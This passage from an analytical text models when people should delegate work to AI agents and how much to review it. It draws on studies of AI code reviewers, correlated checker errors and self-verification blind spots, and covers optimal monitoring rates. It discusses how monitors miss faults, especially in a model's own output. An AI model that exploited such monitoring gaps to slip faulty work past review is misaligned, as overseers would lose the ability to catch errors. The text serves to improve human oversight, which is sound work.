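G(e) = [k − c − (s − p)(V + L)] + [(1 − p)d(e)W − m(e)]

where W = s(V + L) − k. The first bracket is the gain from plain delegation over doing the task herself, and the second is the net gain from checking. With an s of 1, a k of 40 and the developer's single kind of review, G is 25 − 72(1 − p). This is exactly the difference between monitored delegation and self-performance in the running example.

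The worker chooses the depth of checking that maximizes the second bracket, and delegates if G is then positive. Huang and colleagues' main assumptions about detection, d(e), are that she detects nothing without effort and that each additional bit of effort reveals less than the last, because the obvious errors turn up first. They also assume that the cost of checking, m(e), rises steadily or at an increasing rate.

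Workers differ in checking ability, α, which determines how many errors they find with a given effort, and in their speed at doing the task by hand, β. Huang and colleagues prove that a poor checker uses the AI's work unread if she is slow and does the task by hand if she is fast. A good enough checker delegates the task and checks the AI's work, whatever her speed.

In the paper's illustration, V is 8, L is 6, s is 0.75, p is 0.65, delegation is free and k is 5(1 − β). Handing over the task lowers the chance of success from 0.75 to 0.65, which reduces the worker's expected payoff by 0.1 × (8 + 6) = 1.4. She prefers plain delegation to manual work if k is above 1.4, which is true when her speed, β, is below 0.72. Above that speed, the minimum checking ability that makes delegation worthwhile rises quickly, from 0.35 at a speed of 0.8 to 0.59 at 0.9, because a faster worker has less to gain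 from handing the task over.

### Small differences between workers

The same result appears in the running example. Two developers use an agent with a p of 0.75 and spend 5 on each review. The first catches 60 percent of faults, which makes delegating with a review worth 59 to her, so she writes everything herself. Delegating with a review is worth 61 to the second developer, who catches 65 percent and delegates everything. The difference of five percentage points in skill moves all of the coding to the agent and raises the share of modules that fail in use from zero to about 9 percent.

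With an agent at 0.9, which is above the plain-delegation threshold of 0.85, a developer who catches only 30 percent of faults uses the code unread, because reviewing it would reduce her utility from 70 to 69.8. One who catches 35 percent reviews it and gets 70.6. Poor reviewers are therefore cautious with mediocre agents but skip the review with good ones, and both choices maximize their utility.

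A small difference in speed can have an equally abrupt effect. In Huang and colleagues' illustration, two workers both have a checking ability of 0.1. The one with a speed of 0.73 does every task by hand and succeeds 75 percent of the time. The one with a speed of 0.71 delegates every task without checking any and succeeds 65 percent of the time.

Under Huang and colleagues' assumptions, the change from not checking to checking is gradual, although they describe all the transitions between manual work, plain delegation and monitored delegation as abrupt. A worker with a speed of 0.5 starts to check when her ability passes about 0.18. At an ability of 0.2 she catches only about 6 percent of errors, and at 0.3 she catches about 23 percent. The depth of checking changes suddenly only when a quick look reveals almost nothing or getting started takes a lot of effort. Huang and colleagues show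 that it can then jump from zero to a substantial level. Code review is probably often like this, since the developer has to understand a module before she can tell what is wrong with it.

### When someone else bears part of the loss

A worker near a switching point loses very little by picking the wrong option, but her employer may lose much more. Huang and colleagues give the employer its own version of the utility formula. In their illustration, the employer gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure and bears 30 percent of the utility the worker loses through effort. They define a worker's quality as the employer's utility when the worker does what is best for herself.

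An improvement in checking ability can reduce this quality. Suppose two workers both have a speed of 0.8, but one has a checking ability of 0.34 and the other 0.36. The weaker checker does the task by hand and is worth 7.20 to the employer. The better checker delegates and catches about 35 percent of the AI's errors. Her chance of success is 0.743, compared with 0.75 by hand, and she is worth 7.05 to the employer. She gains less than 0.02 for herself by delegating.

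A better AI can make a worker less valuable to her employer. A worker with a speed of 0.75 and a checking ability of 0.1 does the task by hand when p is 0.65, and her value to the employer is about 7.1. If p rises to 0.70, she starts using the AI's work without reading it. Her own utility rises from 3.25 to 3.8, but her value to the employer falls to 6.2, below the illustration's minimum standard of 6.4. If she wrongly believes the AI has improved, she makes the same switch, but her utility falls to 3.1 and her value to the employer falls to 4.9.

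Workers who check well can gain a lot from AI. Two workers with a speed of 0.2 each have a value of 6.3 without AI, just under the standard, so an employer who judged them only on manual work would have no reason to expect AI to affect them differently. With AI, the one with a checking ability of 1 raises her chance of success to 0.79 and her value to 8.1. The other, with a checking ability of 0.1, doesn't check, and her value falls to 4.9.

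If the employer can observe checking, it can pay workers directly for checking. In this illustration, a worker with a speed of 0.5 starts to check at an ability of 0.18, and a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort lowers that threshold to 0.14. If the employer gives workers a larger share of the benefit from success, some check more while others barely change what they do, and the employer pays in either case.

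Time pressure can also rule out the safer options. Huang and colleagues find that when time is limited, some workers who would have done a task by hand delegate it without checking. This makes sense for a single task that the worker can't finish in time. If she has many tasks, their formula implies that she should do as many herself as she has time for and delegate only the rest.

### Which results need the assumptions

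The three-way rule needs only the cost of a particular review, the chance that it reveals a fault, and the other entries in the running example, not how detection improves with effort. The all-or-nothing choice about delegation also requires utility to be linear in x. If Huang and colleagues subtract 0.1x² from utility for the trouble of fitting AI into the work, the worker with a speed of 0.8 and a checking ability of 0.36 delegates about 8 percent of the time instead of always. Varied tasks have a similar effect on a worker's overall record, since she may switch at different points for easy and hard ones.

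The results about employers rest on two further assumptions. The first is that the employer cares more about success, relative to the worker's effort, than the worker does. The second is that better checkers catch more errors at the depth of checking they choose. This could be false if their skill led them to put much less effort into checking.

Huang and colleagues also assume that a worker who redoes a task is as likely to succeed as on any other task. This seems optimistic, because tasks that an AI fails may be harder for people too. In their illustration, a worker with a speed of 0.8 gains 9.5 from catching an error. If her chance of success on the tasks the AI failed were 0.5 instead of 0.75, she would gain only 6, and monitored delegation would need a better checker or a better AI to be worthwhile.

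There is little evidence yet on how well the model fits real work. Huang and colleagues apply it to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays, from a dataset with 33 clinicians and 324 cases. A reading counts as a success only if all 14 of its labels match the experts' labels. The clinician succeeded on 44.7 percent of cases when working alone and 39.5 percent with the AI's output, while the AI alone succeeded on 36.8 percent. Huang and colleagues infer from these figures and the recorded times that the clinician caught about 9 percent of the AI's errors and would do better to work alone.

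The model adds little to that conclusion, since the clinician was both less accurate and slower with the AI. The clinician is faster with the AI only after Huang and colleagues subtract an estimate of the time spent on the interface. They also exclude the cases in which the clinician failed and the AI was right, about 4.9 percent of the total, because the worker in their model never mistakes good work for bad. They present the exercise to illustrate how to fit the model to data, and it doesn't test whether workers switch as abruptly as the model predicts.

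## What makes monitoring and intervention worth paying for

As with the tuberculosis test, a review can improve the current job only if some possible result would change what the developer does next. If she has to deploy the module tonight whatever she finds, or has already decided to rewrite it, the review can't improve this job, although she may still learn something about the agent that helps with later ones.

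According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, control requires timely feedback and the power to intervene. The developer should delegate and review when p is between 0.65 and 0.96, assuming she has both and her reviews are fairly accurate.

### What to do about a fault

Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five kinds of intervention. The delegator can stop the task, take over some or all of it, change the task, tighten or loosen the instructions, or leave the work as it stands and add whatever is still needed to reach the goal. The table gives invented numbers for each kind, in a case where the developer catches a faulty module before it goes live. Using the module would give her a payoff of −100, and W is how much the intervention improves on that.

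| Intervention | Example | Result | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | She discards the module | 0 | 100 |
| Take over | She rewrites it for 40 | 60 | 160 |
| Change the task | For 5, she drops old addresses from the migration, which leaves a module worth 80 | 75 | 175 |
| Tighten the instructions | For 10, the agent tries again and succeeds with probability 0.7 | 30 | 130 |
| Repair | For 15, she adds a script that corrects the wrong dates | 85 | 185 |

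The running example assumes that she takes over. She should pick the intervention with the highest W, but a fault in the basic design may rule out a patch. Letting the agent try again is better than stopping only if its second attempt succeeds more than 55 percent of the time, which may be hard to achieve on a job it has just failed.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that the response to a failed sub-task should depend mainly on whether the task is reversible. The system may automatically hand a reversible sub-task to another delegate, but it should stop at once or call in a human if the sub-task is irreversible and critical. Expected values support this rule if irreversibility means a large L. With an L of 1,000, a second attempt with a 0.7 chance of success is worth −240, while stopping is worth 0.

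### False alarms

Suppose the review also flags 10 percent of good modules, and the developer rewrites every module it flags. She then wastes 40 on each false alarm, so

monitored delegation = plain delegation + (1 − p)dW − pfr − m

If the review wrongly flags 10 percent of good modules (f = 0.1), she should delegate and review only when the probability p that a module is good is between about 0.69 and 0.93. At p = 0.9, ten of every 100 modules are faulty. The review flags eight of them, along with nine of the 90 good ones, so only eight of the 17 flagged modules, or 47 percent, are faulty.

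She should still act on the alarms, because after an alarm, using the module is worth about 6 on average and rewriting it is worth 60. Rewriting is better whenever the chance that the fault is real exceeds r/(V + L), which is 0.2 here. Once p passes 0.97, fewer than one alarm in five is real, so she should use the module even when it is flagged, and the review has no corrective value.

A second look at flagged modules before rewriting them can prevent much of the waste. If 5 more units per alarm let her tell real faults from false alarms with certainty, she spends 85 units on the 17 alarms and saves the 360 that nine needless rewrites would have taken. The second look is worth up to about 21 units per alarm.

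With many checks, the delegator can also choose how readily to flag work. At a p of 0.9, one extra percentage point of detection gains 0.16 and one extra point of false alarms loses 0.36, so flagging more readily is worthwhile only if it adds at least 2.25 points of detection for each point of false alarms. At a p of 0.7, 0.58 points are enough. The delegator should therefore flag a better delegate's work less readily. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports this trade-off in a preliminary study of AI code reviewers, where agents designed to find every hidden issue could bury the real faults among spurious ones.

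ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's work, reports that the company chose to limit false alarms from its code reviewer rather than find every fault. It also reports that OpenAI's developers changed their code after 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. That figure roughly measures how often people found a comment worth acting on, but not how many faults the reviewer missed.

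False alarms also become more common on harder tasks, at least when language models do the checking. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models judged one another's answers and were more likely to reject correct ones when the problem was difficult. The checkers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and on hard problems 39.1 percent of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the checker's own solution. A human reviewer who doesn't understand the task well could make the same kind of error.

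Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who receive too many approval requests start granting them without looking. If the developer ignored half her alarms at random, she would make half as many needless rewrites but also catch half as many faults. At a p of 0.9, the value of delegating with a review would fall from 74.2 to 69.6, just below the 70 she gets by using the code unread.

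### Faults found too late

Now suppose there are no false alarms, but the developer reviews the module a week after it went live, when it has already damaged the records. She can still get a working module by rewriting it, but she can't recover the 100 lost to the damage. Catching the problem at that point improves her outcome from −100 to −40, a gain of only V − r, or 60, instead of 160.

With a late review, the range of p in which monitored delegation is her best option shrinks to between about 0.84 and 0.90. Even at a p of 0.85, a late review improves on her other options by only 2.2, compared with 14.2 for a timely one. If she also has to spend 20 to restore the live system, a catch gains her 40, and a review that costs 5 isn't worth buying at any p.

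An earlier check isn't always better. Faults may be cheaper to repair halfway through the job, but the agent hasn't made all its mistakes yet. If a halfway check revealed 60 percent of the eventual faults and repairs cost 20, dW would be 0.6 × 180 = 108, compared with 128 for the review just before release and 48 for the late one.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* sets out the forms that monitoring can take. The right-hand column of the table adds what each choice mostly affects.

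| Choice | Lighter form | More intensive form | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Check the finished result | Follow the intermediate steps | Time left to intervene; m |
| Observability | Infer progress from traces, such as changed files | Ask for status reports or live updates | Speed and reliability of detection |
| Transparency | See only inputs and outputs | Inspect reasoning and memory too | d and m |
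| Privacy | The delegate reveals its data | A cryptographic proof keeps the data hidden | m, and which faults are visible |
| Topology | Check only the immediate delegate | Rely on signed reports about sub-delegates | Whose d matters |

The features of a task limit these choices. A long job leaves more time for damage before a final check, which favours monitoring the steps as they happen. If the data is private, the delegator may be unable to see what she needs to find a fault. A subjective task makes disputes more likely about whether there is a fault, which probably raises f.

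Tomašev and colleagues recommend that delegators make sure work can be checked before they hand it over. Under their rule of "contract-first decomposition", a delegator splits a task that is too hard to check into smaller ones until each matches a check that someone can perform, such as an automated test. This should raise d and make each check less work, although faults in how the pieces fit together could still go undetected. *DelegateEval* (2026) extends the idea to whole platforms and examines whether their agents keep producing results that others can verify independently.

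Their paper proposes a framework but doesn't test it. *AESP* (2026), which describes an economic protocol for AI agents, calls it a conceptual treatment that leaves implementation open. A delegator can use the framework to work out which quantities to ask about, but she has to get the values elsewhere.

The framework also covers errors found after everyone has accepted the work. A delegate deposits money before starting, and the delegator can challenge the result within a set period. If the developer received the delegate's deposit of 100 for proving a fault, finding one late would again leave her 160 better off. The customers whose records the module had damaged would gain nothing unless she passed the money on.

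Late discovery could be a particular problem with AI agents. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) audits 63 public artifacts connected with such agents. The audit found it much easier to inspect traces of what an agent had done than to find out where its checkpoints were, whether its validators were independent or how anyone could recover from an error. With only a trace, a user can reconstruct a failure but can't stop it. The audit covered only public material, so companies may have controls that they haven't made public.

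### Errors the checker shares with the delegate

A checker's average accuracy is the wrong value for d. If 90 percent of modules work, a checker that approves every module is right 90 percent of the time but catches none of the faulty ones. Even a checker's average detection rate can mislead the developer, because some delegates make errors that are much harder to spot.

Zhou and colleagues found that one of their checkers, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 percent of the wrong maths answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 percent of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other surface errors, while strong models more often made a mistake early and then reasoned consistently from it, so the result looked sound. These three are no longer leading models, but the pattern also held for reasoning models and for a much larger checker.

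Suppose the same detection rates applied to the developer's modules, with a weak agent at a p of 0.7 and a strong one at 0.9. Per 100 modules, the weak agent would make 30 faulty ones, of which 9.6 would get past the review. The strong agent would make only 10, but 8.3 of them would get past. Reviewing the strong agent's work would be worth 2.7 per job, less than its price of 5. A developer who measured d on the old agent and kept using that value after an upgrade would go on paying for reviews worth less than their price.

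The problem tends to be worst when a model checks its own work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checking helped least when a model judged its own answers and most when it judged those of a different model family. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to approve wrong answers from their own family. The study's measure of benefit assumes that the solver can replace a rejected answer as often as necessary at no cost, so it leaves out the 40 that a false alarm costs the developer.

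A model's own errors could be harder for it to spot simply because they are more plausible. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) supports this. On a standard measure of sensitivity, a model scored 1.78 at detecting its own wrong answers, 2.57 for plausible wrong answers it hadn't given and 5.08 for unrelated ones. But plausibility may not be the whole explanation. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, the checkers weren't told which model had produced an answer. Every checker was still more likely to accept its own errors, even after the analysis adjusted for how readily checkers accepted each model's errors.

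Using a different company's model should help, but it doesn't make the errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard, the two gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even across companies. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error rates separately for each pairing of model and judge, against known correct answers.

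*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested different pairs of reviewers on 30 pieces of code and text with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the model that had produced the work found 42.7 percent of the errors. When a model from another company did one of the two reviews, they found 56.7 percent. For the developer, at a p of 0.9, an extra 14 points of detection would be worth about 2.2 per job. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's best model, so the improvement may have come from that model's greater ability rather than from mixing models.

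People and models can also miss the same kinds of error. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest errors for both to detect in a chain of reasoning. A reader can see a contradiction in the text, but can notice an omission only by knowing what should be there. If the agent forgot that some customers have no postal address, the developer might read the whole module without noticing. She would do better to list the cases the module must handle before she sees the code.

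Planted errors, which Song used, make d easy to measure because the experimenter knows where they are. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) also used them, and had people rate whether each critique found the inserted bug and whether it invented others. But planted bugs may differ from the mistakes the delegate makes. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) uses real defects, each traced to the change that introduced it. The best AI reviewers found about a third of them, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1 percent. These defects had presumably got past whoever approved the original change, so they may be harder to find than average.

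With a d of one third, the developer should pay 5 for a review only if p is between 0.83 and 0.91. An automated review might cost her only 0.5, which would widen that range to between 0.80 and 0.99, ignoring false alarms. A cheap, weak check is therefore most useful when the delegate is already fairly good, and it can't make a poor delegate acceptable.

To measure d for her own agent, she could give the checker modules whose faults eventually became known, without saying what was wrong. If it caught 16 out of 20, her best estimate would be 0.8, but anything from about 0.56 to 0.94 would be consistent with the result. The estimate would probably also be too high, because the sample would leave out faults that were never found.

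### Trusting the monitor

According to Castelfranchi and Falcone, control can make up for a lack of trust in the delegate, but the delegator then has to trust the check itself and whoever carries it out.

Suppose the developer pays a colleague 5 to do the review, but he sometimes skips it and reports that the module is fine. If p is 0.9, hiring him is better than using the code unread as long as he does the review at least 39 percent of the time. With a worse agent, for which p is 0.7, her best alternative is to write the module herself, and hiring him is better than that only if he does the review at least 91 percent of the time.

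In a chain of delegation, the delegator may have to rely on somebody else to check the work. Tomašev and colleagues describe an agent A that delegates to B, which passes part of the work to C. A often can't inspect C's work, because it has no contract with C or because B doesn't want to reveal its supplier. They propose that B check C's work and send A a signed report. A would check whether B is good at checking, perhaps with help from a third party that certifies B's methods.

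A signature proves who wrote the report, but not that the report is right. If B catches 80 percent of C's faults and A independently catches 80 percent of the rest, 4 percent of the faults remain. If A checks only the signature, or misses exactly the same faults as B, 20 percent remain. A also has less power to intervene, since it must go through B to stop or change C's work, which may take too long. A cryptographic proof can establish that C ran a particular program correctly, but not that the program was right for A's purpose.

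Software companies already delegate monitoring on a large scale. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that AI systems at OpenAI and elsewhere can produce more code than people can review thoroughly, which makes automated review a practical safeguard. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that OpenAI's reviewer checks every internal pull request (a proposed change to the code) and that more than 80 percent of developers' reactions were positive. The reviewer and the code generator are part of the same Codex model. Given the evidence on self-checking, OpenAI would need to know how often this reviewer catches this generator's faults, which developers' reactions don't show.

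Trębacz also names over-reliance by developers as a new risk. Suppose a developer catches 80 percent of faults and adds an automated reviewer that independently catches a third. Together they catch 87 percent. If she reads less carefully because the reviewer has already approved the code, and her own rate drops to 60 percent, together they catch 73 percent, which is less than she caught alone.

### Keeping the skill to repair

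The developer can rewrite a faulty module for 40 because she still knows how to write one. If the agent does all the routine work, she may lose that ability and some of her ability to recognise a fault. Tomašev and colleagues connect this risk with an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: people lose the practice routine work gave them, yet still have to step in when something difficult goes wrong.

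Suppose after a year she catches only 40 percent of faults, needs 60 units to write or rewrite a module, and succeeds 90 percent of the time. A catch is then worth 120 instead of 160. When the agent's p is 0.9, the value of delegating with a review falls from 77.8 to 69.8, so she stops reviewing and uses the code unread, which is worth 70. Her loss is much larger on a hard job where p is only 0.6. A year earlier, she would have written that module herself and got 60. Now her best option is to delegate and review, which is worth about 24.

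The developer may have followed the three-way rule correctly on every job that led to her skill declining. The rule compares the options for one job at a time and takes her skill as given, so it leaves out how each choice affects her skill later. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a system could occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise give to AI, to keep them in practice. If the developer wrote one module in ten herself, she would lose an average of about 1.8 per job, compared with the 7.8 per job she loses on ordinary work once her skill has declined. That would be worthwhile if one in ten were enough to maintain her skill, but Tomašev and colleagues don't estimate how much practice people need.

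She could instead have a second agent make the repairs. Her own coding skill would matter less, but the value of catching a failure would depend on how often the second agent succeeds at jobs the first has failed. If the two agents have the same weaknesses, the second could succeed at those jobs much less often than it does overall.

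## How much monitoring a given level of confidence calls for

When a developer can choose how deeply to review an agent's work, the best depth depends on how much she trusts the agent. The calculations below assume that her checking doesn't change how the agent works.

### Spending on a single job

Let x now stand for what the developer spends on reviewing a module, and suppose that the chance of finding a fault, if there is one, is

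d(x) = 1 − exp(−λx)

The constant λ measures how productive her reviewing is. If λ is 0.2, each unit of spending has an 18 percent chance of revealing a fault that earlier units missed. Five units give her a 63 percent chance of finding the fault, so she is a weaker reviewer here than in the running example, where five units give her an 80 percent chance. She would need about eight units to reach 80 percent.

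The net gain from reviewing is (1 − p)W(1 − exp(−λx)) − x. She should keep spending until the last unit adds exactly 1 to the value of the faults she catches:

λ(1 − p)W exp(−λx) = 1

Solving for x gives the best amount:

x* = (1/λ) ln(λ(1 − p)W)

If λ(1 − p)W is 1 or less, even the first unit of monitoring isn't worthwhile, so she should not monitor. When W is 160, this holds for p above about 0.97.

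| p | Best option | Spending on review | Faults caught | Modules that fail in use | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Write it herself | 0 | – | 0% | 60 |
| 0.70 | Delegate and review | 11.3 | 90% | 3.1% | 61.7 |
| 0.80 | Delegate and review | 9.3 | 84% | 3.1% | 67.7 |
| 0.90 | Delegate and review | 5.8 | 69% | 3.1% | 75.2 |
| 0.95 | Delegate and review | 2.4 | 38% | 3.1% | 80.6 |
| 0.98 | Delegate, use unread | 0 | 0% | 2.0% | 86 |

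Below a p of about 0.67, the developer is better off writing the module herself, so she spends nothing on review. Her spending jumps to its highest level, 11.8, at 0.67, where the agent is only just good enough to use. It then falls steadily as p rises, reaching zero at 0.97.

The failure rate in the table stays at 3.1 percent whenever she reviews. She stops reviewing a module when the chance that it still has a fault has fallen to 1/(λW), or 1 in 32, which doesn't depend on p. A better agent therefore saves her time but doesn't make the modules she puts into use more reliable, unless it is good enough that she doesn't review them at all.

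Spending rises slowly with the stakes. Doubling either W or the agent's failure rate adds 3.5 units. If V and L both rose from 100 to 1,000 while a repair still cost 40, W would rise from 160 to 1,960, but her spending at a p of 0.9 would rise only from 5.8 to 18.3.

Better reviewing tools (a higher λ) can either raise or lower the best amount of reviewing effort. At a p of 0.9, that amount is 4.7 if λ is 0.1, 5.8 if it is 0.2 and 4.6 if it is 0.4. She puts in less effort with poor tools because extra reviewing finds too little to be worth much, and less with very good tools because she finishes sooner. For any λ, the best amount is at most 37 percent of (1 − p)W, which is what she would gain by catching every fault without any effort.

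The exponential formula implies that enough effort will find any fault. If she could never find a fifth of the agent's faults, she should spend less on checking (4.7 instead of 5.8 at a p of 0.9), even though about 5 percent of modules would then fail in use. The formula also leaves out what checking teaches her about p for later jobs, which can justify checking more.

### When checking is all or nothing

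Suppose instead that each unit of spending adds 20 percentage points to the chance of detection, so that 5 units make it certain. Each unit then brings an expected gain of 0.2 × (1 − p) × 160 and costs 1, so the developer should buy all 5 if p is below about 0.97, the same threshold as before, and none if it is above. Her trust in the agent therefore determines whether she reviews its work but not how thoroughly, and she spends the same 5 units whether p is 0.7 or 0.95.

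If the developer spot-checks a random share of 100 similar modules, the benefit and the effort both rise in proportion to that share. For the review in the running example, she should therefore check every module if p is below 0.96 and none if it is higher. Spot checks can still make sense if she is short of time, wants to estimate p, or has a delegate who will work harder knowing that a check might come.

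### How often to check work that never ends

Some delegated tasks have no finished product to review. Suppose the agent copies new customer records from one system to another around the clock. Faults begin at a rate of z per hour, and each causes b in damage for every hour it goes unnoticed. A check costs m and reveals any fault.

If the developer checks every T hours, she spends m/T per hour on checks. A fault is equally likely to begin at any moment between two checks, so it lasts T/2 hours on average and does bT/2 worth of damage. Altogether,

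cost per hour = m/T + zbT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives

T* = √(2m/(zb))

If a check costs 4, a fault does 200 of damage an hour until it is caught, and one fault occurs per 100 hours, she should check every 2 hours. She then pays 2 per hour for checks and loses an average of 2 per hour to damage. These two amounts are always equal at the best interval. If the fault rate fell to a quarter of its current level, the best interval would double to 4 hours, so the agent has to become four times as reliable before she can halve the number of checks.

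Because the rule takes a square root, misjudging the fault rate by a factor of four in either direction changes her checking interval by only a factor of two. She would then check every hour or every 4 hours, which would cost her 5 per hour instead of 4, or 25 percent more.

Checks that miss some faults should be more frequent. If each check independently finds 80 percent of the faults present, the average fault lasts three quarters of an interval instead of half, and the best interval falls from 2 hours to about 1.6. Checking more often does not help with faults that every check would miss.

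The rule also holds only if damage builds up at a steady rate. If the damage from a fault grew with the square of its duration, as it might if corrupted records spread to other systems, the interval would depend on a cube root instead of a square root, and cutting the fault rate to a quarter would lengthen the interval by only 59 percent. If the agent could delete the whole database in a second, no interval would be short enough, and the developer would have to approve such commands before the agent ran them.

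### Sharing one review budget among many jobs

A developer with several modules and limited reviewing time should make the last unit she spends on each worth the same. Otherwise she could gain by moving a unit from a module where it does little to one where it does more. If h is the value of that last unit, the amount for each module is

x = (1/λ) ln(λ(1 − p)W/h)

and any module for which λ(1 − p)W is below h gets no review. When she has all the time she wants, h falls to 1, which is what a unit costs, and the formula is the same as for a single job.

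Suppose she has three modules, with p = 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95. Reviewing them separately would take 19.5 units, but she has only 10.

| How she divides 10 units | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.95 | Value of faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value of the last unit | 7.7 | 2.3 | 0 | 43.6 |
| In proportion to (1 − p)W | 6.7 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 42.7 |
| Evenly | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 35.0 |

Dividing review time in proportion to risk, defined as (1 − p)W, is nearly as good as the exact rule and much easier to do. Importance alone is a poor guide. A module with p = 0.99 and W = 1,600 deserves the same review time as one with p = 0.9 and W = 160, because both have a risk of 16.

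In this example h is about 2, so an eleventh unit of reviewing time would add about twice as much value as it uses up. The shortage also changes what she should delegate. With unlimited reviewing time, delegating the weakest module and reviewing it was slightly better than writing it herself, but with only 10 units she should write it herself and review the other two properly, for a total of 215.8 instead of 213.6. This assumes that only reviewing time is short. If she had no time for writing either, she might have to delegate the weakest module anyway.

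### Minimal Oversight

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, offers a more ambitious theory of how to spread oversight over a range of tasks. Its main variable, α, is the share of each kind of task that a delegated system may handle under supervision. The delegator minimises a total burden, subject to a target for successful work. For each kind of task, the burden is α² multiplied by √g, where g = 1/(p(1 − p)) and p is the delegate's success rate before anyone corrects its work. The quantity g is the Fisher information, a statistical measure of how sharply outcomes distinguish one success rate from another close to it. The solution, up to a cap for each kind of task, is

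α proportional to p√(p(1 − p))

which is highest when p is 0.75.

α measures delegated work, not reviewing time, so its peak at moderate reliability isn't advice to review moderately reliable delegates the most, which would contradict the rule of equal marginal value. But the formula is odd as a rule for delegating work. Before the caps apply, an agent with a p of 0.99 gets only 30 percent as much work as one with a p of 0.75, and less than half as much as one that fails half the time. Azevedo explains the decline at high p by noting that review rarely finds errors there, but that is a reason to review a strong agent less, not to give it less work. The peak comes from the choice of burden, which rises without limit as an agent approaches perfection and has no term for the errors that a review would catch.

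The paper's separate rule for which work to review first has a similar problem. Azevedo describes the rule as concentrating on the most uncertain outcomes, but it ranks tasks by g, which is lowest when p is 0.5 and success is most uncertain.

Two other results are more useful, and neither needs the Fisher information. One is the minimum share of work that a delegator must review to reach a target success rate, assuming that every fault she finds gets repaired:

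share reviewed ≥ (target − p) / ((1 − p)d)

In Azevedo's example, the delegate succeeds 55 percent of the time, the reviewer catches 65 percent of errors and the target is 80 percent, so the reviewer has to check 85 percent of the work. In the running example, the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time and the developer catches 80 percent of its errors, so she would have to review 63 percent of modules to reach 95 percent. Even reviewing every module would get her only to 98 percent. A delegator who must meet an outside standard, such as one in a contract, can compare it with this maximum to find out whether delegation is feasible.

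The other result is that correction makes the delegate look better than it is to anyone who sees only the finished work, which Azevedo calls masking. In the example above, if all the work were reviewed, a delegate with a p of 0.55 would appear to have a p of 0.84.

Masking is especially dangerous for a developer who follows the spending formula. If p is 0.7, she spends 11.3 on each review, and 96.9 percent of the modules she puts into use work. If she then takes 96.9 percent as her estimate of p, she will stop reviewing, because that is exactly the point at which the formula calls for no review, and 30 percent of modules will start to fail. The same would happen at any p in the range where she reviews, because spending the right amount always brings the failure rate down to the level where reviewing is no longer worthwhile. Azevedo recommends recording results both before and after correction,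 which would prevent the mistake.

The theory also has its own formula for how long a system can run before a person must step in. This "autonomy time" is the margin between the system's expected quality and the minimum acceptable quality, divided by the rate at which quality drifts downwards. In a reconstructed software workflow with 2,400 items, the margin is 0.064 and the drift is 0.012 per period, which gives about 5.3 periods. If the drift fell to a quarter of that rate, the autonomy time would quadruple, whereas the square-root rule only doubles the interval when the fault rate falls by the same proportion. The autonomy time doesn't account for the effort a check takes or for damage that occurs while quality is above the minimum. It is also an average, and in the underlying model quality falls below the minimum before then more often than not, so a cautious delegator should check sooner.

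The evidence comes from simulations and that one reconstructed workflow. In the simulations, policies that relied on corrected results gave agents 36 percent too much authority. Autonomy time fell in proportion to drift, as predicted, although the formula overestimated autonomy time by about 20 percent. The simulator shares the theory's assumptions, so these results are checks of the mathematics. Azevedo acknowledges this and lists the main assumptions: agents don't adapt to the reviewer, the reviewer's catch rate is fixed, and errors at different stages are independent. The main experiments also include no comparison with strong alternatives, such as existing methods for deciding which software to test.

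### How much review people can supply

Reviewing time has become scarce at some software companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests. By April 2026, the volume of pull requests was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer had doubled. The typical pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

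The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to about 21 percent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a roughly fixed amount of careful attention to give.

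For example, under the spending formula, if the developer had to halve her spending at a p of 0.9, from 5.8 to 2.9, she would catch 44 percent of faults instead of 69 percent, and 5.6 percent of modules would fail in use instead of 3.1 percent. To keep failures at 3.1 percent with the reduced spending, she would need an agent that failed 5.6 percent of the time instead of 10 percent.

He and colleagues found no such deterioration. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. The code may have become more reliable, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for. But these measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems, and the study measured neither p nor d. It is therefore evidence against a sudden collapse in quality,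 but it doesn't show that the company reviewed enough. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools, so its volume of code may have grown more than is typical.

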